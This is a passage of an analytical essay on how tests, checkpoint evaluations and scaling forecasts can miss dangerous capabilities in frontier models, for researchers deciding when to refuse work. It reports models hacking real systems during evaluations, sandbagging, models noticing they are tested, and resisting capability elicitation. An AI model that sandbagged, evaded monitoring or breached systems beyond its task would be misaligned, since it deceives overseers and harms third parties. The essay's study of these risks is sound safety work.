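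| Company has the result | 1 August, at 144 units | Late May, at 231 units | 1 August, at 519 units |

The fourfold trigger matters only when progress speeds up, because at the normal pace the six months run out first. Anthropic dropped the trigger in February 2026, and in November it disclosed that it had met its research threshold, which covers a doubling in the pace of progress.

A researcher can use the same arithmetic to decide how early to stop. At the normal pace, effective compute can grow 3.6-fold in the seven months between one test and the result of the next. To be sure of stopping before 100 units, the researcher would have to refuse once a test showed that the model had reached about 28 units (100 / 3.6). In the last column of the table, growth is 13-fold, so the researcher would have to stop at about 8 units.

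The sixfold buffer Anthropic originally aimed for would only just have covered the fourfold trigger and a month of testing at double pace (4 × 1.44 ≈ 5.8). But in October 2024 the company acknowledged that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques.

These figures assume smooth growth, but companies introduce new models in steps, and a model with three times the effective compute is not necessarily three times as dangerous. They also show the longest wait the rules would permit. A company can test more often, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

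### Testing checkpoints during training

If a company tests checkpoints, it can pause a run as soon as one gives a worrying result. The researchers on that run then learn of the danger while they still have work to refuse. But a checkpoint may be weaker than the finished model, as Anthropic acknowledged in its first policy. Version 2.2 of the policy therefore required testers to give a model at least basic fine-tuning to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. They also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve with further training before the next assessment.

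If a checkpoint does well on a sound test of a dangerous task, a researcher has a strong reason to refuse work on the rest of the run, because the ability already exists. A poor result is much weaker evidence that the rest of the run is safe to work on, because reinforcement learning can later bring out abilities that the checkpoint did not show.

Later checkpoints are not always stronger. Anthropic found that some snapshots of its Claude 4 models did better on tests related to weapons, and others on cyberattacks or autonomy. For its internal report on the models' capabilities, it compiled the scores from all the snapshots. This guards against testing only a weak snapshot, but it also gives lucky scores more weight. Suppose five equally capable snapshots each take a test of 200 questions, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the best of the five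 scores will average about 4 points too high (1.16 × 3.5). That is a small error to accept for the sake of caution, although it could push a model's score over an indicative threshold.

Testing early can also expose faults in the tests. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some interim checkpoints inferred that there was only one, because a variable name in the test environment included "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test, partly because of this flaw. A company that finds such a flaw partway through training has more time to correct it before deciding about the finished model.

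Monitoring gives a much faster signal than scheduled tests. OpenAI's new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity during training. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But monitoring reveals only what a model tries to do, and a model that could attack a power grid might never try to while being trained to repair software.

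More frequent testing also creates more chances for an accident. A realistic test of hacking ability gives a model something to attack, and the intrusion into Hugging Face happened during such a test. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system. The model had reached the internet because an outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on US congressman Ted Lieu's website. Axios reported that Anthropic's models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

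Precautions against such accidents can in turn delay the measurement. When OpenAI stopped models from executing code after the July intrusion, it probably interrupted many tests as well as training. Many of Astra's workloads were still on hold on 18 August.

A researcher who refuses all work on a model that might be Critical also refuses to run the tests that could show whether it is. They could instead decline to train the model further but agree to test it in an isolated environment, and refuse any test in which the model might reach the internet.

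## Whether tests understate what a model can do

Even a timely test result can be too low, because both checkpoints and finished models may have abilities that the tests did not bring out. A researcher who trusts a low score might keep working on a model that has already passed the threshold at which they meant to refuse.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may decline questions it could answer. Testers can also give a model poor tools, stop it too soon, or skip the extra training on similar tasks that a determined attacker might give it. OpenAI tried several kinds of prompting and supporting software on Astra, but still called its results a lower bound on what the model could do.

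*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have brought them all out. The problem is less serious for misuse, since terrorists can exploit only the abilities that people manage to bring out, but a model acting on its own could use abilities that its testers never found. A researcher who mainly fears losing control of AI therefore has more reason to distrust a low score than one who mainly fears terrorism.

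OpenAI's testers try to match a capable attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a similar standard but acknowledges that there is no clear point at which to stop, because further improvement is always possible. Someone may also discover a better technique after a company has released a model, which would make the old score too low even though the model hasn't changed.

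*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which, on certain tasks, changing the method used to bring out a model's abilities affected the results much more than moving from one model version to another. A researcher who compares a new model's score with an old one's should first check that both models had the same tools, time and prompts.

Scoring rules and faulty questions can also lower results. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking tasks, OpenAI gave Astra credit only if it broke in through the intended flaw. That rule makes sense for measuring one skill, but a real attacker could use any flaw that worked. OpenAI also found that an older test of AI research contained problems that no model could solve under the test conditions. Astra scored 0 per cent on a protein test that OpenAI has since retired. Picking one of the five candidates at random should have been right about 20 per cent of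 the time, so a score of 0 is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Refusals and Astra's biology scores

OpenAI uses four tests to help judge whether a model has reached its High threshold in biology. One has 60 multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the know-how scientists pick up in the laboratory and seldom write down. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 80 per cent, based on experts' consensus answers.

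Astra scored 63.33 per cent, well below the threshold, but it refused many of the questions or gave cautious, incomplete answers. When OpenAI counted all of these responses as successes, the score rose to 90.00 per cent, so the result depends on how they are scored.

The two scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, so Astra refused or sidestepped about 16 questions and got 6 wrong. It would have needed 10 of those 16 to reach the threshold of 48. Guessing at random among the four options would have added about 4 correct answers, for a score of 70 per cent. Matching its accuracy on the 44 questions it answered would have added about 14, for a score of 86 per cent.

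SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, leaves refused questions out of its calculation, which in effect assumes that the model would have answered them as accurately as the rest. For a model that gets most of its other answers right, that seems more plausible than assuming it would have guessed at random, although the questions Astra refused may have been harder.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With 60 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 76 per cent for the measured score and from 82 to 98 per cent for the adjusted one. Neither includes 80. On the other three tests, the treatment of refusals makes no difference to the verdict:

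| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra as measured | Refusals counted as successes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% | Above either way |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% | Below either way |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% | Above either way |

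Astra passed three of the four tests with the adjustment and two without it. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High capability, as it had GPT-5.6 Sol, and noted that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. A researcher who had promised to stop only if the model passed all four tests would have kept working.

A helpful-only model is a more direct solution, because testers can see its answers instead of guessing what a model that refused would have said. OpenAI used one for some of its tests of the Critical threshold in biology, which ask a model to predict the results of laboratory experiments. Removing refusals made little difference. On a test about how changes to a protein affect its function, the ordinary version of Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. On a test about how viruses enter cells, the scores were 0.42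 and 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75.

Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four current Critical tests, so refusals probably did not hide a Critical ability in biology. The thresholds are less certain, because OpenAI found them difficult to set and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

### Time and computing power

A model that fails a short test can succeed when given more time. OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. They gave it web access, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents, which are helpers that work on parts of a task, but no expert hints. Astra succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours.

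A test that ended after one day would have recorded a failure, and one that ended after 29 hours would have recorded a success against only the weaker version. With 64 subagents, the full 41 hours allowed for up to about 2,600 hours of work, although the subagents probably did not all run throughout. Astra needed no more than 12 hours to break into a hardened operating system, so the right time limit depends on the target.

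More computing power has a similar effect on other models. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker could get these gains without special skill by paying for more tokens.

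In the institute's simulated attack on a company network, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of 32 steps with the smaller budget. A 59 per cent gain would raise that to almost 16 steps, although 59 per cent is a maximum and may not apply to this model. If a company had set its threshold at half the steps, the model would fall far short with the smaller budget but, with that gain, nearly reach it with the larger one. Averages can also mislead, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one good run. The best run in the study completed 22 steps.

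### Why Irregular saw weaker results

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability for AI developers, got a less alarming result with the same model. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and devices, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest class, Elite. Irregular also saw no success against fully hardened targets, whereas OpenAI's experts had watched Astra break into both a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

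The targets explain part of the difference. In Irregular's browser challenge, Astra ran its own code inside the browser, but the testers had switched off the sandbox, which separates a website's code from the rest of the computer. A complete attack would also have needed a way through the sandbox. Astra found one in OpenAI's test, but Irregular's challenge didn't test for that ability.

Irregular's Elite targets may also be harder than the ones OpenAI chose. Irregular has to predict how difficult each challenge is, because it does not plant flaws or know what attack will work. The predictions are rough, since Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges classed as Hard but only 30 per cent of those classed as Medium.

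Differences in the effort each test allowed could explain the rest. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes fixed budgets of time or tokens for each challenge, but Irregular's report on Astra does not give their size. If they allowed less than 29 hours, Astra's attack on OpenAI's browser would have counted as a failure under Irregular's rules. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to run Astra on the Elite challenges with the time and subagents OpenAI allowed, or repeat OpenAI's browser test within Irregular's budget.

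The two results are compatible even without that experiment. OpenAI's test shows that Astra can break into some hardened targets. Its failures on the seven Elite challenges are only weak evidence that it cannot break into others, because a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each challenge would fail all seven about 6 per cent of the time ((2/3)^7 ≈ 0.06).

Scores can also change when the tester updates the test. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or 10 per cent. In the later report on Astra, Sol solved 15 per cent of a larger set. A researcher who had set a threshold of 12 per cent would have found Sol below it in the first report and above it in the second. Irregular revises its challenges as software changes and advises against comparing results from different versions.

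### Abilities that ordinary testing misses

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues described how much developers can improve a finished model without expensive retraining, for example with better prompts and tools. A small amount of further training can also bring out abilities that prompts miss. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues measured how well such training works by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained models to do well at tasks such as coding and mathematics only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to restore full performance without the password.

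On tasks that required long answers, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning still often worked.

These results are encouraging for tests of biological knowledge, because experts can write good examples. They are less reassuring about OpenAI's Critical thresholds, some of which describe abilities beyond those of most experts. Greenblatt and colleagues warned that the method may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds the ability of the people writing the examples. They also used fairly small models, and the hidden abilities were ones they had hidden on purpose. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) raises the possibility that a model could resist training designed to bring out its abilities.

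Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, would also make a score too low. After testing Astra with instructions to underperform, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. OpenAI did not report that Astra had held back on its capability tests.

Sandbagging would be easier for a model that can tell when it is in a test, and Astra's written reasoning often includes remarks that it may be in one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at a high effort setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent. In OpenAI's simulation of its staff's ordinary coding work, the rate was 9.6 per cent for Astra and 2.8 per cent for Sol.

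Both exercises examined Astra's behavior rather than its capabilities, so they do not show that its biology or hacking scores are too low. But they do make a low score from such a model less reassuring. A high score on a sound test is still just as good evidence of capability, because a model cannot break into a browser without the ability to do so.

### How tests can overstate ability

Tests can also overstate what a model can do, which could lead a researcher to refuse harmless work. If testers count every refusal as a success, a model that refuses every question scores 100 per cent, so an adjusted score can rise simply because a company has made its model more cautious. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of the biology tests, and OpenAI attributed the largest jumps in reported scores mostly to safety training. SecureBio's results are consistent with this, as Astra scored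 65.9 per cent and Sol 66.5 per cent on its test of knowledge about human pathogens.

A model may also have seen the answers during training, which researchers call contamination. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest effort setting that OpenAI tried. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one instead.

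OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 31.5 per cent. Contamination probably does not account for the whole drop, because the scoring seems to differ. On ExploitBench, a model gets full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds. The newer score appears to be an average over several attempts, since 31.5 per cent of 20 is not a whole number. If a model had a 31.5 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, it would succeed at least once in five attempts about 85 per cent of the time (1 − 0.685^5). The real figure would be lower, because some flaws are much harder to exploit than others.

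Contamination does little to weaken the finding that Astra is Critical. OpenAI also relied on the browser and operating system tests, in which Astra used unpublished flaws. Recalling known flaws can also be dangerous, since many computers still run software that contains them.

Tests also become less useful as models saturate them, which means scoring close to the maximum. OpenAI suspects this has happened to two of the biology tests Astra passed, on tacit knowledge and unpublished procedures, and is considering retiring both. When most new models pass a test, researchers learn little from another pass about whether the latest model is more dangerous than the last. Saturation can also hide progress. Astra solved 99.2 per cent of the problems in a software analysis test when given four attempts at each, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement in a successor.

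Even a new and uncontaminated test can exaggerate the danger if it measures knowledge that a novice could not put into practice. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing people who use a model with people who have only conventional tools, such as web search, and also testing the model alone. If 4 in 100 novices completed a task without the model and 20 in 100 did so with it, the model would have raised their success rate fivefold.

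Trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task can take months. For safety, participants must do a harmless substitute task, and success at it may not predict success at the real one. But these trials could show that a model is less useful to an attacker than its test score suggests, or that a person and a model together achieve more than either could alone.

### When the threshold lies between the two scores

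If a model passes a sound test without any adjustment for refusals, as Astra did in virology, a researcher can accept the result. If it fails even when every refusal counts as a success, as Astra did on published procedures, refusals do not explain the failure. This adjusted score is still not an upper bound on the model's ability, because the model might do better with more time, better tools or further training.

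When the threshold lies between the two scores, as on the tacit-knowledge test, the researcher should ask for a better measurement. Testing a helpful-only model can show whether refusals lowered the score, and a longer run can show whether the time limit did. If contamination is likely, the testers need new questions.

Until the result arrives, the researcher should act as if the model had crossed the threshold, but only when deciding on work that would strengthen the dangerous ability or be hard to undo. The researcher would then refuse to write new hacking tasks for the model or publish its weights, but could still improve its safeguards, help with the tests or work on unrelated features. OpenAI did something similar when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It added safeguards while its testers gathered more evidence.

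Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe is worse than raising a false alarm. For a single researcher, a false alarm may mean only a few weeks on other tasks, but it could also drag on for years or make them lose their job. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand what test result would let them return to the work.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends conservative thresholds to allow for imperfect elicitation. Researchers deciding when to refuse work can base such a safety margin on measured effects. Suppose someone would stop work once a model could complete 16 of the 32 steps in the British network test with 100 million tokens. If their employer tests with only 10 million, they should stop when the model completes about 10 steps (16 / 1.59 ≈ 10). But a researcher who allowed for every conceivable weakness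 in a test would refuse work on almost every new model. They should add a margin only where they know of a specific problem, such as a short time limit or frequent refusals by the model.

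## Whether a dangerous jump can be predicted before a training run

Even a perfect test requires an existing model, at least a checkpoint, so a pretraining engineer who wants to refuse before contributing needs a forecast of what the finished model will be able to do. Developers can predict one property of a planned model very well, but knowing it doesn't help much in judging whether the model could carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a weapon.

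### What scaling laws predict

In pretraining, a model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is low when it gives high probabilities to the tokens that do follow. As developers add parameters, data and computing power, the average loss falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. A simple version is L = (N/c)^α, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants. Because α is negative, the loss falls as N grows. A company can train several small models, fit the constants to their results and predict the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

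Loss is an average over everything in the data, from recipes to computer code. Researchers measure it in nats, and a loss of L nats means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^−L. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9 nats, that probability rises from 13.5 to 15.0 per cent. An engineer who knows only the predicted loss cannot tell whether the model will become slightly better at everything, or much better at writing attacks on software and hardly better at anything else.

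### The dispute over emergence

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend in smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23.

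Experts can also misjudge why a model fails at a task before such a jump. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training method was the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general type, with about eight times as much compute, and PaLM did better than chance.

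Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a test gives credit for a sum only when every digit is right, a model that gets most digits right still scores zero. When Schaeffer and his colleagues counted the wrong digits instead, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. On a larger test, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

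Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models gave higher probabilities to the right answers well before their scores rose above chance. But they could not predict from this at what size the scores would start to rise. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found two multiple-choice tests on which the jump remained even when they measured the probability of the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the reported jumps were artefacts of scoring, and did not rule out real ones.

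The best evidence that some jumps are real comes from tracking models during training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained small models of five sizes, with ten runs at each size that differed only in their random starting values. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump.

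The jump happened when the model's attention heads, which control how earlier tokens influence a prediction, learned the pattern the task needed. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from a later checkpoint into the one from just before the jump, the earlier checkpoint could do most of what the later one could.

The timing was partly random. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while others of the same size did. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but at different points in training. If dangerous abilities arise in the same way, a company that knew everything about its plan for a run could still give only a probability that the model would acquire one. These models had at most 410 million parameters, though, and the tasks were very simple. A large model's hacking skill depends on many such abilities, and its overall score may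 rise more smoothly than any one of them.

### Why completed attacks can jump

For someone worried about cyberattacks, it matters little whether a jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring, because a real attack also either succeeds or fails. An attacker who completes only 19 of the 20 steps needed to shut down a power station has not shut it down.

If a model completes each of 20 steps with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack with probability p^20:

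| Success rate at each step | Success rate for the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The success rate at each step rises by less than a quarter from the top of the table to the bottom, while the success rate for the whole attack rises about seventyfold. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same calculation to explain the jumps in arithmetic and concluded, reassuringly, that the underlying skill improves predictably. But the number of victims depends on completed attacks. As Wiblin puts it in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, straight lines on graphs "don't preclude huge jumps in practical impact".

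The table also shows how a small test can miss that a jump is near. If testers let a model with an 80 per cent success rate at each step try the whole attack 20 times, they have a 79 per cent chance of seeing no successes. They might conclude that the model cannot carry out the attack. An attacker who could try 100 times without getting caught would have a 69 per cent chance of at least one success.

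Researchers can therefore get an earlier warning by asking for the success rate at each step, which is easier to forecast than the rate of completed attacks. But averaging the steps can mislead them. A model that succeeds 99 per cent of the time at 19 steps and 10 per cent of the time at the last one completes about 8 per cent of attacks. A forecaster who applied its average of 94.6 per cent to all 20 steps would expect 33 per cent. If further training brings the weak step up to 99 per cent, the average rises by less than five points, but the completion rate jumps to 82 per cent. Forecasters should look for the step the model fails most often and ask how soon a model might learn it.

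### Why test scores are hard to forecast

Even on ordinary tests, scores are much harder to predict than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing attempts to predict task performance from the loss of smaller models. The results closely fitted a linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases, and small changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

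Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined five families of models on 12 such tests. On a science test, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer closely followed training compute for about 90 per cent of the questions. When they compared that probability with the probabilities of the other options, as a multiple-choice test does, the share of questions fell to about 40 per cent.

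To predict a model's score, a forecaster has to predict how the model will treat each wrong answer as well as the right one. For example, a small model might give the correct answer to a question a probability of 20 per cent and a wrong answer 10 per cent, and so get the question right. A larger model might give them 30 and 35 per cent and get the question wrong, even though it has learned more about the correct answer.

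Many of companies' biology tests are multiple-choice, so this problem affects them directly. It matters less for hacking tests, in which a model either breaks in or does not, but those tests have the problem of many steps.

### Methods for forecasting a jump

Forecasts work best once models have begun to succeed at a task. Before it trained GPT-4, OpenAI predicted some of the model's scores using models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. It is harder to predict when models that still perform at chance will start to improve.

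Snell and colleagues tried to predict such jumps by finetuning weak models, which means giving them extra training on the task. They found that finetuned models begin to succeed at a smaller scale than models that see only a few examples in the prompt, and that more finetuning data lowers the scale further. They finetuned partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data, recorded where improvement began for each amount, and extrapolated to almost no data to predict when a model without finetuning would begin to succeed.

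They checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on four tests. All four predictions fell within 0.1 nats of the loss at which success actually began. To see how early the method could work, they left out the more advanced versions of the small model. The method could still predict the jump from models with about a quarter of the necessary compute on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, but it needed models with about half on tests of common sense and grammar.

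Whether that is enough warning depends on the size of the next run. A method that works fourfold ahead could cover a run with three times the compute of the company's last model, but twofold would be too short, and neither could cover a run with ten times the compute. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that high-stakes decisions may need much longer warning. They also doubt that finetuning will work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Carrying out a cyberattack requires combining skills in this way.

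The method has another problem when the ability is dangerous. To forecast when models will be able to design a pathogen, someone has to write examples of pathogen design and train a small model on them. A researcher who has promised never to write such examples would have to refuse to help with the forecast, or make an exception for small models that are kept isolated.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) addressed the different question of what an existing model will do when many more people use it. A model might give no dangerous answers in 1,000 test requests and several in the millions that follow its release. Every request has some probability of producing a dangerous answer, even if the first try doesn't. The researchers estimated these probabilities, took the ten highest and found that the highest values grow in a regular way as the number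 of requests increases, so they could extend the pattern to a larger number of requests.

When researchers used 900 requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1 per cent could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent. The method also assumes that later requests will resemble the test requests, but attackers change their approach when one fails. It could help an engineer decide whether to prepare a model for release, but it needs a finished model, so a pretraining engineer could not use it.

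A third method gives a warning during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained small models on an artificial language and predicted when each would learn induction, the ability to recognize a repeated sequence and continue it as before. Earlier research had shown that a simpler mechanism, an attention head that attends to the previous token, forms first, so Howe used its formation as a warning that induction would follow.

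Across 30 runs that differed only in their random starting values, the alarms came in almost exactly the same order as the models learned induction. The typical alarm came 975 training steps before the ability appeared, about 15 per cent of the run. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on new models. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different language.

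Howe also tried to cause false alarms by designing a language in which the simpler mechanism was useful for other reasons and preventing the models from learning induction. The alarm went off in all ten of these runs. Combining the alarm with a measure of the model's behaviour removed the false alarms.

In 80 runs, the alarm came about 84 per cent of the way through the time the model took to acquire the ability. If the same proportion held for a dangerous ability that arrived on day 60 of a run, the alarm would come on about day 50, and engineers would have about ten days to stop the run.

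Howe does not claim that the method works on the largest commercial models, and gives several reasons:

- Researchers know what comes before induction, but they do not know what comes before most dangerous abilities.
- A company trains each of its largest models once. It has no comparison runs in which the ability could not form, so it cannot measure how often the alarm would be false.
- A change in the training method can make an alarm tuned on earlier runs unreliable.
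- Nobody knows why the alarm comes at 84 per cent, or whether the figure would be the same for other abilities and architectures.

Howe's experiments covered a single ability in two-layer models and ran on one consumer graphics card. They are good evidence that the cause of a jump can be detected before the jump appears in a score. A company could use the same approach for a dangerous ability only after someone had found a reliable early sign of that ability.

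Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to estimate a model's potential for harm from its test scores. A company would first run trials of how much its existing models help people with a harmful task, then fit an equation relating the results to the models' scores on ordinary tests. For a new model, it could put the test scores into the equation and repeat the slow human trials only if the estimate was worrying. Before a training run there are no scores, so the company would have to use predicted ones, and any error in them would carry over into the estimate of harm.

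### The difficulty with reinforcement learning

Scaling laws describe pretraining, but some of the most worrying abilities may come from reinforcement learning. Two companies could pretrain identical models, and then one could train its model to write legal summaries while the other trained its model to break into computers. Snell and colleagues measured how advanced a model was by its pretraining loss, which would be the same for both models, so their method could not distinguish the two plans.

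The training that follows pretraining makes forecasts from compute less reliable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports, citing other research, that models pretrained with similar amounts of compute can differ widely for this reason. It therefore estimates how well the best models at each level of compute perform, instead of predicting a typical score. If models pretrained on a given compute budget usually score 55 on a hacking test but the best reach 75, a cautious researcher should plan for 75 unless they know that the company will leave hacking out of the later training.

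Reinforcement learning makes forecasting easier in one respect, because staff choose the tasks. If a plan includes thousands of computer security exercises, an engineer can tell which ability will probably improve, though not by how much. To estimate the amount, a company can do smaller runs first, as OpenAI did in August 2026 while its largest run was on hold. But none of Snell, Jones or Howe tested whether a small reinforcement learning run can predict the result of a large one, and a model may need a long run before it solves its first difficult task and begins to earn rewards for it.

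### How forecasts fared against Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. The tests mostly measure how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

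A researcher who extended the trend would therefore have expected a model this good at exploiting flaws in about November 2026. If they had planned to stop in August to leave a safety margin, the model would already have existed by then.

Official estimates also understated the pace of progress. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Over five months, capabilities would grow by a factor of about 1.5 at the first rate and 2.1 at the revised rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

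It was unclear at that point whether progress had sped up for good or jumped once. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* later found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the earlier trend. That makes a one-off advance by Anthropic a less likely explanation.

The jump also depended on which version of Mythos Preview the testers used. An early checkpoint performed very close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic shared in April was much stronger. Some people who dismissed the model as hype had seen results from the early checkpoint. In one simulated attack, the April version completed every step in 3 of 10 attempts, while no other model had completed the attack in 10 attempts. The 20-step calculation predicts this kind of change, because a model that fails every time and one that succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts may differ by only a few percentage points in their success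 rate on each step.

The evidence of a jump in finding flaws, a separate skill from exploiting them, is weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have found more simply because they searched harder. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily checked software. Epoch AI knew of no public test of finding flaws that was still hard enough to separate the best models. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity requires a model to find flaws as well as exploit them, so a good forecast of exploitation alone would not have been enough to predict whether a model would cross it.

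A forecast also depends on which trend the forecaster uses. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, describes an analysis by Ramez Naam in which Mythos Preview's score on the general Epoch Capabilities Index was well above the trend for Anthropic's own models but not above the trend for all companies. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed that the analysis was meaningful. If it is right, the model's general ability would have surprised a forecaster who looked only at Anthropic's earlier models, but not one who looked at the whole industry.

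By November, the general index had also risen faster than its trend. Epoch AI's brief of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The leading score in May had been 160, and the trend was about 14 points a year, so a simple forecast for November would have been 167. The leading score rose by twice the expected amount. This comparison is rough because it starts from one model's score instead of the fitted trend, but Epoch AI also judged that the new model had exceeded the earlier trend.

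These forecasts all missed in the same direction. A trend line can still help a researcher decide whether to join a run, but recent experience suggests moving the forecast up and allowing for a large error.

### Turning a forecast into a refusal rule

A researcher can refuse whenever the chance of crossing a threshold is above a limit they have chosen. Suppose a company expects its next model to score 70 on a hacking test, and a score of 80 would suggest a dangerous capability. If the company's forecasts were always exact, the researcher could join the run. Since forecasts can be wrong, the researcher needs to know how far they usually miss to estimate the chance that the model will reach 80.

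If the company's last four forecasts missed by 6, 4, 11 and 9 points, the typical error is about 8 points (√((36 + 16 + 121 + 81) / 4)). Using this as the standard deviation and assuming that errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold is 1.25 standard deviations above the expected score (10 / 8). The model then has about an 11 per cent chance of reaching it. If the standard deviation is 12, the chance is about 20 per cent:

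| Expected score | Chance of reaching 80 with a standard deviation of 8 | With a standard deviation of 12 |
|---|---|---|
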